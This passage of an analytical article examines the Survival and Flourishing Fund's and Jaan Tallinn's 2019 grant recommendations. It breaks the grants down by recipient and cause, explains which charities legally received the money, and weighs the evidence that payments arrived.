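| GCRI | Research on catastrophic risk | $30,000 | – | $30,000 |
| Laboratory for Social Minds | Research on social thinking at Carnegie Mellon University | – | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Jason Crawford | Writing on the history of progress | – | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$920,000** | **$1,090,000** | **$2,010,000** |

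Two of the larger recipients, Ought and Median Group, had launched only the year before, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Ought had received $50,000 in the Long-Term Future Fund's April round, a fifth of what SFF and Tallinn now planned to give it.

SFF and Tallinn gave the Longevity Research Institute almost equal amounts. Tallinn gave ALLFED thirteen times as much as SFF did, while CFAR got three times as much from SFF as from Tallinn.

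### Which causes got the money

The next table sorts all 35 grants by field. The community building row covers 80,000 Hours, CFAR, LessWrong 2.0 and the Berkeley community hub. The AI row covers Ought, Median Group, AI Impacts, the Future Society, Modeling Cooperation and the conference. The catastrophic risks row covers ALLFED, the Future of Life Institute, CSER, GCRI and the parliamentary group.

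| Field | 2019-Q3 | 2019-Q4, SFF | 2019-Q4, Tallinn | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community building and training | $650,000 | $190,000 | $170,000 | $1,010,000 | 35% |
| AI | – | $290,000 | $360,000 | $650,000 | 22% |
| Catastrophic risks, other or several | $230,000 | $90,000 | $230,000 | $550,000 | 19% |
| Longevity | – | $160,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 | 10% |
| Everything else | – | $190,000 | $190,000 | $380,000 | 13% |

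Almost three quarters of the money in the first round (Q3) was for community building, compared with 18% in the second. This is weak evidence of a change in strategy, because SFF may have chosen the Q3 recipients without an open call, and it had more kinds of work to choose from once it had invited applications.

The AI row is probably too low, because several organisations worked on more than one risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) studied seven topics, but most of its 2019 funding was for AI, according to its *2019 Annual Report*. Counting GCRI and the Future of Life Institute under AI would raise AI's share from 22% to 30%. Even OAK had some connection to AI. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, an essay on AI alignment research, credits this "monastic community in the Berkeley hills" with supporting the work.

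About a third of the Q4 money ($680,000) was for longevity and the miscellaneous group, most of which had no obvious link to existential risk. SFF's stated goal covered humanity's long-term "flourishing" as well as its survival, which could include longer lives and better-run cities. The S-process may also have contributed, since one enthusiastic Recommender could be enough to get an unusual project funded. The published amounts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

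The money mattered much more to some recipients than to others. GCRI's annual budget was about $250,000, so the $90,000 recommended for it over the two rounds would have covered more than four months. 80,000 Hours had the largest total, $390,000, but Open Philanthropy gave it about twelve times as much in 2019 ($4,795,803). SFF's $130,000 for the Future of Life Institute was more than the $100,000 listed for that year in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute*.

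### How to count the grants

Readers who rely on the main table on SFF's website will underestimate the 2019-Q4 round. The table includes SFF's 14 grants but none of Tallinn's 15, so the round appears to total $920,000, less than half the real figure. It omits six recipients, including the Topos Institute. The rest of Tallinn's money, $720,000, is missing from the totals of nine recipients that SFF also funded.

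This also distorts comparisons with later years, because the table includes Tallinn's grants from 2020 on. Its 2019 rows add up to $1.8 million and its 2020 rows to about $5.4 million, which looks like a threefold increase. Adding Tallinn's missing 2019 grants brings that year's total to $2.89 million, so the total less than doubled.

The named recipient often wasn't the charity that legally received the money. CFAR was the receiving charity for $570,000 over the two rounds, about a fifth of the total, with $260,000 of this for LessWrong 2.0 and $310,000 for CFAR itself. The two are easy to confuse in the Q3 table, which lists the purpose of the LessWrong grant only as "General Support".

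MIRI was the receiving charity for $100,000, all of it for AI Impacts, which it hosted. Neither round recommended anything for MIRI's own research, although MIRI had been one of BERI's main grantees and was still getting money from BERI directly.

Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs was likewise the legal recipient of $230,000: $140,000 for ALLFED and $90,000 for GCRI. ALLFED (2019) called the organization its fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money on behalf of a project without charity status of its own. ALLFED wanted to become independent, but its registration was delayed.

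The charity named to receive an organization's grants can also differ between the rounds. CSER's Q3 grant was to go to the University of Cambridge and its Q4 grants to Cambridge in America, a separate charity that raises money for the university. Adding up grants by receiving charity would therefore split CSER's $110,000 in two. A payment made directly to the university would also be missing from Schedule I of the tax return, which lists only domestic grants.

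The amount that Tallinn and SFF paid out as a result of the Q4 round could be higher or lower than $2.01 million, because the list shows recommendations, not payments. SFF warned that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange, and that it might add others later. It described the list as "most" of the endorsed recommendations, and the list also omits vetoed grants.

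### SFF's grants and its starting money

SFF recommended $1.8 million from its own account over the two rounds, about 90% of the roughly $2 million that BERI had given it. These figures exclude Tallinn's $1.09 million, which he gave separately as a Funder.

The starting grant was thus large enough to cover everything SFF recommended from its account in 2019. SFF seems to have meant to spend the money quickly, since it committed nearly all of it within a few months.

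Too much is unknown to conclude that SFF had $200,000 left at the end of the year. SFF gives only an approximate figure for the starting grant, and a 5% error in it would change the remainder by half. Some grants may have been paid later or not at all. Fees, investment returns and gifts from other donors would also have changed the balance.

BERI no longer controlled the money, so the close match between the two sums doesn't show that it chose SFF's grantees. The sums do overlap, though. A total of 2019 grants for existential risk that included both BERI's $2 million to SFF and SFF's $1.8 million to others would count most of the money twice.

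### Evidence that the money arrived

GCRI provides the best confirmation of a payment. In *September 2019 Newsletter*, its director of communications, de Neufville (2019), announced a $60,000 award from SFF, "a new donor-advised fund" at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The amount and source match the Q3 table. Announcing an award doesn't quite confirm that the money arrived, but GCRI later thanked SFF for its support in its annual report.

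The newsletter makes it even less likely that the Q3 grants came from Habryka's call, since SFF had almost certainly awarded at least this one before the call closed.

The evidence for ALLFED is less direct. In its report for the following year, ALLFED (2020) thanked both SFF and Tallinn for "their grants and funding this year", without giving amounts. ALLFED isn't among the recipients in either of SFF's 2020 rounds, so it most likely meant the $10,000 and $130,000 from 2019-Q4. If so, the money arrived in 2020 and wouldn't appear in 2019 tax returns. Tallinn joined ALLFED's board in 2020, so he may also have funded it outside the rounds.

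AI Impacts also names SFF as a supporter but gives no date or amount. The organization received recommendations in several later rounds, so this acknowledgment can't confirm the 2019 grants.

BERI itself also funded ALLFED, one of the Q4 recipients, in 2019. ALLFED's report for that year credits BERI and two other funders with making much of its research possible. BERI was not the source of any grant in either round, so this must have been a separate grant, not part of the $140,000 that SFF and Tallinn planned to give ALLFED.
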